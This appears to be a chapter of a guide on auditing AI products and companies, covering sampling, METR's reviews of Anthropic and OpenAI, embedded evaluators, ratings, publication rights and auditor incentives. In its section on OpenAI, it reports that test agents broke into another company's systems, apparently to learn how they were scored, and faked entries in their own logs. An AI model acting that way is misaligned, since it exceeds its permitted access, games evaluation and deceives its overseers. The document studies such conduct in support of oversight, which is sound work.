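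Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. But an auditor who recorded the first answer without checking it would have relied on a doubtful fact, so it is worth asking for the evidence behind the most important answers.

### Interviews at several levels

An auditor can learn a lot by asking people at different levels the same question, such as what happens when the queue of flags gets too long. The head of safety might say that the company calls in extra reviewers. A shift manager might say that she leaves the least alarming flags until morning, and a reviewer might admit to closing old ones unread. These answers can differ without anyone lying, because the head of safety may only know the written procedure. The auditor should be able to tell which account is right by checking the rotas and the review log.

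METR planned to interview Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers and so couldn't repeat them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and also let METR contact other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had completed only one interview and found no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good, but one interview is very little evidence. Volunteers may be unusually happy or unhappy with their employer, so an auditor should choose most interviewees from a full staff list and add a few people who have left.

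### Rerunning the company's tests

Suppose the company's records show that the filter caught 970 of 1,000 test disclosures. The auditor picks 200 of those disclosures at random and runs them through the version customers use today. If the filter catches about 194, the new test supports the company's result. If it catches only 180, the difference is too large to be chance, and the auditor has to find out whether the filter has changed or the original record was wrong.

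The auditor should also ask how many times the company ran its test. A filter that really detects 94.5% of disclosures has about a one-in-four chance of scoring 95% or better on a set of 1,000 messages. If the company tries five different sets and reports the best result, that chance rises to nearly 80%. The published result would be accurate but misleading, and the auditor would need the full list of test runs to see why.

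### Tracing one release decision

Next, the auditor traces a recent release from the test evidence to the approval. For an update to the crisis filter, the auditor would collect the raw test results, the summary that managers read, any objections and the final sign-off. Comparing these records may show that the summary omits a bad result or that the approval is dated before the test finished. The auditor, rather than the company, should choose the release, and should also examine one that the company delayed to see what it takes to stop a launch.

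Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 shows why the steps in between matter. Anthropic had to judge whether the model, given better tools, could soon replace an entry-level researcher. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought this was possible within three months. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that three of them had originally called it likely and two had called it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

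The five employees may have changed their answers because they misunderstood the question at first, or because they felt pressure to give the convenient answer. METR was very uncertain how much pressure mattered, because it had no detailed description of the follow-up. An auditor tracing this decision would ask for the original answers and the follow-up messages, then speak to each employee separately. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the changed answers in its own system card.

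### Comparing policy with practice: the one-hour claim

Under the example company's policy, a trained person reviews every flag within an hour. A program can use the database to check how quickly every flag was reviewed, but it can't check whether the person who closed a case was trained, on shift or paying attention. The auditor therefore draws 200 flagged cases at random and checks each against the conversation, the rota and the training records.

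Suppose 12 of the 200 took longer than an hour. That is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 10%. The company promised to review every flag within an hour, so one late review would make the claim false. The interval shows how serious the problem is, since at 110,000 flags a week it corresponds to about 3,300 to 11,000 late reviews.

The auditor should then check when the late cases occurred. If 40 of the 200 flags came in between midnight and 6 a.m. and 9 of those were late, the night-time rate is 22.5%, compared with about 2% for the rest of the day. With only 40 cases, the true night-time rate could be from about 12% to 38%, so the auditor should draw a larger sample from those hours before reporting a figure.

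Even a perfect review log covers only the conversations the filter flagged. At a 95% detection rate, about 500 clear disclosures a week never reach a reviewer. If the company makes the filter less sensitive and it catches only 80%, that number rises to 2,000. Review times would probably improve because reviewers would have fewer flags to read, so an auditor who looked only at the log could conclude that the product was better run when it had become more dangerous.

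The auditor must therefore sample unflagged conversations too, concentrating on those that scored just below the filter's threshold. It also helps to run a second, deliberately oversensitive detector and have clinicians read what it flags.

Both methods could still miss the same unusual messages. The auditor can check for this with cases from a source that doesn't depend on any detector, such as parents' complaints or emails to customer support. If 100 of these cases involve a clear disclosure and the filter flagged only 70 of them, its real detection rate is probably well below 95%. People who complain aren't typical users, so this check is better at revealing a problem than at measuring it.

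### METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR has published detailed accounts of two assessments that relied on inside information. In early 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. That summer it investigated an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the second assessment.

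| | Anthropic's sabotage report | OpenAI's agent incident |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | A small METR team | Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group |
| Time | Three weeks, from February 11 to March 4 | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits between July 29 and August 16 |
| Material | The unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it | More than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning |
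| Contact with staff | Written discussions, including more than two dozen requests for information | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Company's control over publication | Could redact sensitive material or veto the whole review | Could redact any non-public information |
| Changes for confidentiality | METR reworded one minor point | OpenAI allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning and removed some technical details |

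In the Anthropic review, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found parts of the argument weak. It thought the model might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests, and that a survey of 16 people was poor evidence about what the model could not do. It also recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

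METR also read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, so it could judge what had been removed, which readers of that version couldn't do. It considered the redactions reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside.

But METR said its confidence in its conclusion depended partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers wouldn't have that evidence before a launch. METR also had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. When Anthropic disclosed privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems, METR became slightly more worried about undetected problems in the others.

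In the OpenAI investigation, METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found faked entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments. Auditors therefore have to consider that an agent may have altered its own log.

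The investigation also shows how to test whether a company has handed over enough transcripts. On the first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. That selection could easily leave out agents that behaved in unexpected ways. METR reported the limitation, and OpenAI provided a much larger set. METR then took 100 random messages from the agents and looked for the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

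Three people couldn't read that much material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that METR didn't catch for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. METR couldn't rule out that the analysing agents had lied. An auditor in this position should at least repeat the most important searches with another developer's model.

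The larger limitation was scope. OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added. The questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, which also covered the days before and after the attack. METR hadn't seen that account in advance and didn't check it. METR's work is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but not about how well OpenAI managed them.

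### The proposals for embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies for longer periods. He wanted the industry to slow down and thought these evaluators could verify whether it had. Krywko reports that Amodei promised them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact secrets, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavorable.

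OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the idea.

Six days later, more than 100 people signed an open letter setting out what such an arrangement would need. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

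- Evaluators are independent of AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and control what they write.
- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies can't sue evaluators or cut off their funding in retaliation for unflattering conclusions.
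- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees doing similar work, including private conversations with staff.

Many of the signatories lead organisations that could be hired under these terms, so they could benefit from the letter, though they also have experience of the problems. The conditions on retaliation and private conversations go beyond what METR had at OpenAI in August, when it had to request each set of data.

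### What companies have put in place

The terms were still under negotiation in mid-October. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

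Company observers would make interviews much less useful. A reviewer who closes old flags without reading them is unlikely to admit it in front of a colleague from head office. A reasonable compromise would be to allow observers when evaluators handle model parameters or source code, but not during interviews.

The ban on working at a rival makes sense for individuals, who can't forget what they have read, but it would do more harm if applied to whole organisations. METR worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. A group that had to choose one of them would depend more heavily on that company and couldn't compare it with others.

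On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, evaluators get "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will test four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can say so.

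This is a real improvement on six days and seven questions, though still short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. The open letter called for readers to see organisations disagree about the same evidence, but these four mostly cover separate subjects, so that will rarely happen. Goodfire's independence is particularly doubtful because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

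Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. By early December, the OpenAI projects were too new to show whether an evaluator's finding could delay a release.

### Whether embedded evaluators can stay independent

Evaluators who work in a company every day may come to see things its way. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators will get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have become "almost your friends." Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." But keeping evaluators out of the building would cut them off from the people they most need to talk to.

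Evidence from other industries supports this worry. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied thousands of factory inspections and found that inspectors reported fewer violations at factories they had inspected before.

Some evaluators have ties to AI companies before they arrive. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes staff moving between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund much of the field. For example, the head of one organisation in the AI Evaluator Forum used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such moves make it harder for outsiders to trust a favourable report, though they don't prove bias, and few people learn how a frontier AI company works without having worked at one.

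One remedy is to rotate evaluators. Bak-Coleman notes that the open letter's model resembles the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of resident inspectors. The commission has traditionally limited inspectors to seven years at one plant. AI evaluators would probably need to move sooner, perhaps every year, because the teams are small and the work is intense. But newcomers take time to understand what they are seeing. At OpenAI, METR learned only on its third visit that a word it had taken for a stage of the agents' project was an agent's name.

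Paired teams can reduce that problem. One team works inside the company and gets to know its staff and systems, while the other stays outside, reads the evidence and challenges the draft. The outside team has no friendships with staff to influence its judgment, but it depends on the inside team to bring it the right evidence, so it should be able to request records directly from the company.

Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, does not cover recent employment or pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who receives a job offer at four times his salary in the middle of an assessment. A one-year ban on joining the assessed company would remove most of that temptation. A long ban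 on auditors hiring former AI company staff would be harder to justify while qualified auditors are scarce.

None of these remedies deals with an evaluator's wish to be invited back. In its OpenAI report, METR said it had been aware that its work might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It said this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

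METR has also criticised a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on AI systems automating research, and said the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. But a replacement evaluator would face the same pressure as METR, even if staff rotated often, as long as companies could choose which evaluators to give access.

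## Turning findings into a published rating or opinion

The audit of the example chatbot produces test results, review logs and interview notes that few people will read. Most readers will see a page or two, and many parents will see only a grade.

### Opinions and grades

An auditor's opinion is a statement about particular claims over a particular period, with reasons and a list of what the auditor did not examine. For the example chatbot, it might read as follows:

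> Between March 2 and May 29, the auditor examined version 4.1 of the main app, in English. The crisis filter detected 970 of 1,000 clear disclosures, which supports the claim of at least 95%. The company does not review every flag within an hour, since 12 flags in a random sample of 200 took longer. Of 400 teenagers recruited through their parents, 340 (85%) were in teen mode, which does not support the claim of 90%. The auditor did not examine the older version that the company sells to tutoring firms.

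Financial auditors report their conclusions in four standard forms. In a clean opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts them except for a named problem, and in an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them as a whole. If the auditor could not get enough evidence to judge the accounts, they issue a disclaimer. The example company would get a clean opinion on its detection claim and an adverse opinion on its one-hour claim. If it had refused to hand over the review log, the auditor would have had to disclaim an opinion on review times.

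Opinions can also express conclusions that don't fit on a single scale. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A single grade could not have conveyed both findings. In its review of the February edition, METR found the company's argument inadequate but accepted its conclusion because of other evidence.

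In a published opinion, the stated exclusions matter as much as the conclusion. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that the reviewers did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Without that statement, readers could easily assume that METR had approved the omission.

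A parent choosing an app on a phone won't read any of this, so grades are still useful. A rater can publish a grade for parents and link it to an opinion for schools, journalists and anyone else who wants to know what the grade covers.

### From many tests to one score

Raters usually build a score in three steps, each of which discards information. They set a threshold for each test, combine the tests into categories, and combine the categories into an overall rating.

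For the example chatbot, a rater might judge crisis response by five equally weighted tests: the filter detects disclosures, the reply names a suitable helpline, the chatbot asks if the user is safe, staff review every flag within an hour, and a linked parent gets an alert. If the chatbot passes only the first two, it scores 40 out of 100. It would score the same whether 6% or 60% of reviews were late, so the rater should publish the measurements along with the score.

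Suppose the chatbot scores 40 for crisis response and 90 in each of seven other categories, such as privacy and help with homework. The plain average of the eight scores is (7 × 90 + 40) ÷ 8, or 83.75. Under a lowest-score rule, the overall rating is 40. A red-line cap limits the rating only when a product fails in a category where failure could cause very serious harm. If a score below 70 for crisis response caps the overall rating at 50, the chatbot gets 50.

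The difference between the rules is clearer when a second chatbot has the same scores in a different order, with 90 for crisis response and 40 for homework help.

| Rule | First chatbot: crisis response at 40 | Second chatbot: homework help at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.75 | 83.75 |
| Lowest score | 40 | 40 |
| Red-line cap | 50 | 83.75 |

A parent who saw the plain average would probably think both chatbots were good and wouldn't know that the first one handles crises badly. Under the lowest-score rule, she would see a low rating for both, but she couldn't tell whether the chatbot had responded badly to a suicidal teenager or botched an algebra lesson. Only the red-line cap separates the two products. But a rating of 50 could also mean that a product is mediocre at everything, so the rater should print the reason next to the number, as in "50, capped for crisis response."

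Raters could instead give crisis response more weight in the average. To bring the first chatbot down to 70, they would have to give that category 40% of the weight. But a chatbot that scored 100 for crisis response and 50 for everything else would then also get 70. In any weighted average, high scores in some categories can make up for a failure in another, and that seems wrong when the failure is in responding to suicidal users.

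With caps, a small measurement error can cause a large change in the rating. In the 300-conversation test described earlier, a filter with a true detection rate of 97% has only a 45% chance of showing that it meets the 95% claim. If failing that test triggered the cap, a chatbot that otherwise deserved 90 could fall to 50 in one round and recover in the next without any change to the product. A rater that uses caps therefore needs large samples for the tests that trigger them.

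Common Sense Media rates children's products using a table instead of a numerical formula. For each harm, staff choose one of five levels of consequence, from negligible to severe, and one of five levels of likelihood, from unlikely to expected, and the table gives the resulting risk level. A harm with limited consequences cannot rate above Moderate. One with significant consequences rates Moderate even if it is unlikely, and Unacceptable if it is probable. The organization's red lines strongly influence the final rating, which also depends on the judgement of researchers and advisers, who consider how many children use the product and whether families can turn off a risky feature.

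That flexibility is sensible, but the published table doesn't attach percentages to words like "infrequent" and "probable", so two careful raters could choose different columns. A miss by the example filter is infrequent for one teenager in crisis but certain for the company, which can expect about 500 a week even if the filter performs as claimed. A rater should therefore state whether it means the risk to one user or to all of them.

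### How far raters disagree

Investors have used ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records for decades, and the raters often disagree about the same company. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), the economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six prominent ESG raters. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies, which predict whether a company will repay its debts, typically correlate above 0.9.

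The economists sorted the raters' hundreds of indicators into common categories, then calculated how much of the disagreement came from each of three sources. Differences in scope, meaning which subjects a rater includes, explained 38%. One rater might count a company's lobbying while another ignores it. Differences in measurement explained 56%. One rater might measure working conditions by staff turnover and another by lawsuits from employees. Differences in the weight raters gave each subject explained the remaining 6%.

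They also found signs of a halo effect. A company that scored well in one category tended to score well in the same rater's other categories, which suggests that the rater's general opinion of the company affected its specific scores. Raters of AI products could reduce this effect by having a different person grade each category without seeing the other grades.

A rater's choice of formula can matter a lot for AI products, despite the 6% figure. The study approximated each ESG rating as a weighted sum of category scores, which doesn't capture a rule like the red-line cap that moved the result by more than 30 points in the example above. The study is more useful for showing that publishing the weights won't explain most disagreements. Readers need to know what each rater measured and how. For example, two raters could both report a "crisis score" for the same chatbot, even though one counted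 replies that named a hotline and the other counted flags from the filter.

Some disagreement between raters is healthy, because they can reasonably care about different things. But a company that gets one good grade and three bad ones will advertise the good one. A comparison site could make this harder by showing all of a product's current ratings together, with a line on what each one covers.

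### Ratings of AI companies

Some organisations grade AI companies as a whole. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators from public sources and a survey of the companies. A panel of outside experts then used this evidence to assign letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got grades in the D range. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people.

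Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced with researchers at other universities, gives companies up to 100 points for disclosing information about their models and business. In its December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was about 41.

The two indices measure different things, so they can give different impressions of the same companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on safety in one and 11 points apart on transparency in the other. IBM's transparency score of 95 is good evidence that it discloses a lot, but not that its models are safer than Anthropic's. Stanford's researchers present their index as a measure of transparency, though readers who see only a league table may miss this.

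Disclosure can raise a company's score even when the results it discloses are bad. If one company publishes a test in which its crisis filter caught 70% of crisis messages, and a competitor keeps its own result of 97% private, the first company would score higher on an index that gives a point for publishing. The Future of Life Institute's index has a milder version of this problem. Its experts judge the substance of what they read, but they mostly read what companies have chosen to publish or include in survey answers. A company with a well-written policy and a neglected safety team could therefore score higher than one with the reverse.

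Raters should consider disclosure, since it lets outsiders check a company's work, and a company that withholds its results may be hiding bad ones. They could score disclosure separately from safety and use a range for the safety score when evidence is missing. If a rater looks for ten safeguards, confirms six, finds that one is absent and can't find out about the other three, the safety score is between 60 and 90. Publishing that range avoids treating missing evidence as proof of failure, and a company with good safeguards can narrow the range by letting an auditor check them.

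### The dispute over who controls publication

An audit can use evidence that no index has, but the company may then want a say in what the auditor publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators editorial freedom in September, but on October 13 Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. This is hard to settle because the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, according to another person, who knew of past dealings with the companies.

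The companies' position seems to have softened during the talks. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved past that demand. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

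Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Sizov, 2026) reports the terms. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

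This is a clear improvement on the sabotage review earlier in the year, which Anthropic could have vetoed entirely. But the exception for new firms is a weakness, because a new evaluator has the least experience dealing with the company and probably the most to lose by complaining. An inexperienced firm may well misunderstand a model, but the company could address that by commenting on the draft.

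METR's first major report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, even without a veto, redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

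That is a plausible reason, especially for a report about how to speed up AI research. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but they couldn't examine it. METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where they are relying on its judgement.

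The same work shows why it helps for an outsider to read both the public and private versions of a company's report. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty.

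### Correcting errors, redacting secrets and vetoing conclusions

An audited company should have the right to correct factual errors and a limited right to redact secrets, but no right to veto a conclusion. Auditors and companies often confuse these three rights when they negotiate publication.

A company should have a chance to correct factual errors before the findings are published, because it is the most likely to notice if, for example, the auditor has misread a time zone and counted daytime reviews as night-time ones. Common Sense Media shares its findings with a company before publication and considers its comments on factual matters, but the company can't approve or edit the report. Brundage and colleagues, in their paper on frontier AI auditing, also want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. A correction, such as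 "the log uses Pacific time", should come with evidence. An objection that "the finding lacks context" is an argument and belongs in a published response from the company.

Redaction protects things like users' identities, unfixed security flaws and real trade secrets, but a company may misuse it by calling an embarrassing finding confidential. If the example company asks the auditor to delete the finding about late reviews because its staffing levels are confidential, the auditor can remove the staff rota and still publish the 6% figure.

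A veto also makes favourable reports less believable, because readers can't know how many unfavourable ones the company stopped. A right to withdraw silently can have nearly the same effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. None of the four could block the report, but each could leave the project silently at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left when it saw the results. METR disclosed this arrangement and acknowledged that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. It may have needed to allow silent exits to persuade four competitors to join, but future projects should name any company that withdraws.

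METR has also told readers in several ways how much the redactions matter. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR staff member Sato listed what it had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions or the tone. For the four-company report, METR said it had noted every company redaction that was important to its conclusions. But METR decided what counted as important, and some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. In the October assessment of Anthropic, it warned readers that most of the best evidence was missing. These statements would be easier to compare if every auditor used the same form and counted every redaction, however minor.

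### A workable publication procedure

The auditor and the company should agree on the procedure before the work begins, when neither knows whether the result will be flattering. For the example chatbot, it could work like this:

1. **Comment period.** The auditor sends the company a draft and gives it ten working days to reply. METR gave the four companies in its pilot a week's notice of publication, which is tight for a long report. If the company doesn't reply in time, the auditor publishes anyway.
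2. **Corrections.** The company lists factual errors and attaches evidence. The auditor decides which to accept, and keeps a record of every change to a conclusion.
3. **Redactions.** The company marks each passage it wants to remove and gives a reason from a list in the contract, such as user privacy or an unfixed security flaw. The public report shows the place, length and reason for every cut.
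4. **Disputes.** If the auditor thinks a redaction is unjustified, an arbitrator whom both sides chose at the start rules on it within five days. The arbitrator can decide only whether the passage is secret, and has no say over the conclusion.
5. **Redaction statement.** The auditor states whether a reader with the full evidence might reasonably reach a different conclusion, and identifies any finding that rests mainly on redacted material.
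6. **Full report.** The company's board gets the unredacted version on the day of publication, as does the regulator where the law provides for it.
7. **Publication.** The auditor publishes the report on its own website, with the company's response and the date on which each finding expires.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division between a public summary and a full report for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. They also want every report to follow the same structure, covering its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The full report matters most when the public version is heavily redacted, because directors can use it to ask managers about the missing evidence.

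Some findings can't wait ten days. If the auditor discovers a phrase that turns off the crisis filter, it should tell the company the same afternoon and keep the phrase out of the public report until the company has fixed the problem. The contract should limit how long the phrase can be withheld, perhaps to 90 days, so that the company can't keep it out indefinitely by saying it is still working on a fix.

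A company may also repair its product during the comment period. Common Sense Media notes such changes in its reports. The auditor should publish both the original result and the retest, for instance that the chatbot failed to alert parents on May 12 and passed on June 9. Readers need the first result to know that families had spent months with a broken alert, and the second to know that it has since been fixed.

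### Expiry and withdrawal

Configuration drift can make findings out of date, so each one should have an expiry date and a list of changes that make it expire sooner. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) named the version it had reviewed, dated February 11, and promised an updated review if later changes to the report materially affected its opinion. That promise covers changes to a document. Product audits need similar triggers for changes to the product, and the company has to tell the auditor when one occurs.

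Different findings can expire at different times. The detection result for the example chatbot might last six months, but expire immediately if the company changes the model, the filter's sensitivity or the hidden instructions about crises. The finding on review times would still hold under a new model, but would expire if the company moved the night shift to a contractor. If the company changes the filter on July 10, the rating page should mark the detection result as expired that day and leave the other findings in place. It should also remove the overall grade, which depends on crisis response, until the auditor has run another 1,000 test conversations.

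Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the timing of checks on how quickly things change. They propose periodic reviews of slow-moving things such as safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of the product's behaviour. For the example chatbot, a program could send 50 test disclosures a day and alert the auditor if detection dropped suddenly. If the true detection rate fell from 97% to 80%, misses would rise from about 10 a week to about 70, and the auditor would notice within days even if the company had not reported a change.

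An expired finding may have been correct when the auditor published it. Withdrawing a finding is more serious than letting it expire, because it means the auditor no longer stands by it. The auditor should withdraw a finding if it learns that the company supplied false records or hid a change that should have triggered a retest. The old report should stay online with the date and reason for the withdrawal at the top, because a school that relied on it in March needs to know in July which part was wrong.

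## Paying for audits without buying the result

The example company's audit could cost as much as $1 million. In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a financial reason to be lenient.

### What an honest finding can cost

Suppose the example company pays its auditor $1 million a year, and both expect the arrangement to last another five years. The auditor finds that reviewers read 6% of flags late. If publishing this finding creates a 40% chance that the auditor loses the contract, the auditor's expected loss is 40% of $5 million, or $2 million.

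Hiding the finding is also risky. Suppose the auditor would face a $10 million penalty if someone uncovered the omission. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected penalty is $0.5 million, and an auditor who cared only about money would hide the finding. If the chance is 30%, the expected penalty is $3 million, and the same auditor would report it. The break-even chance is 20%, where the expected penalty equals the $2 million the auditor would expect to lose by reporting.

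These sums depend heavily on the auditor's circumstances. A large firm that keeps 20% of the fee as profit and can easily move its staff to other work loses $0.4 million on average by publishing, so even a 5% chance of the penalty outweighs that loss. For a small firm that built its team around one client, the expected loss is much closer to the full $2 million. Other clients may also avoid an auditor known for being severe. If publishing carries a 10% chance of losing each of three similar contracts, the expected loss rises to $3.5 million, and a 30% chance of the penalty no longer outweighs it.

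Even without a bribe, an auditor might accept a weak excuse or describe a serious problem as minor. The calculation suggests making hidden findings more likely to come out and stopping the company from taking the fee away. Researchers in India have tested both remedies together.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up their numbers.

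Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. They put a random half of 473 factories under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. This covered the cost of proper measurements and a modest profit. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees.
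3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without the auditors expecting it. Those auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would look plausible.

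Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This is strong evidence that the arrangements mattered, because the result can't be due to the new system attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, and readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have.

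The factories also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on honesty. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could easily have been due to chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

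The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

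The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also warn that the people repeating the readings might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

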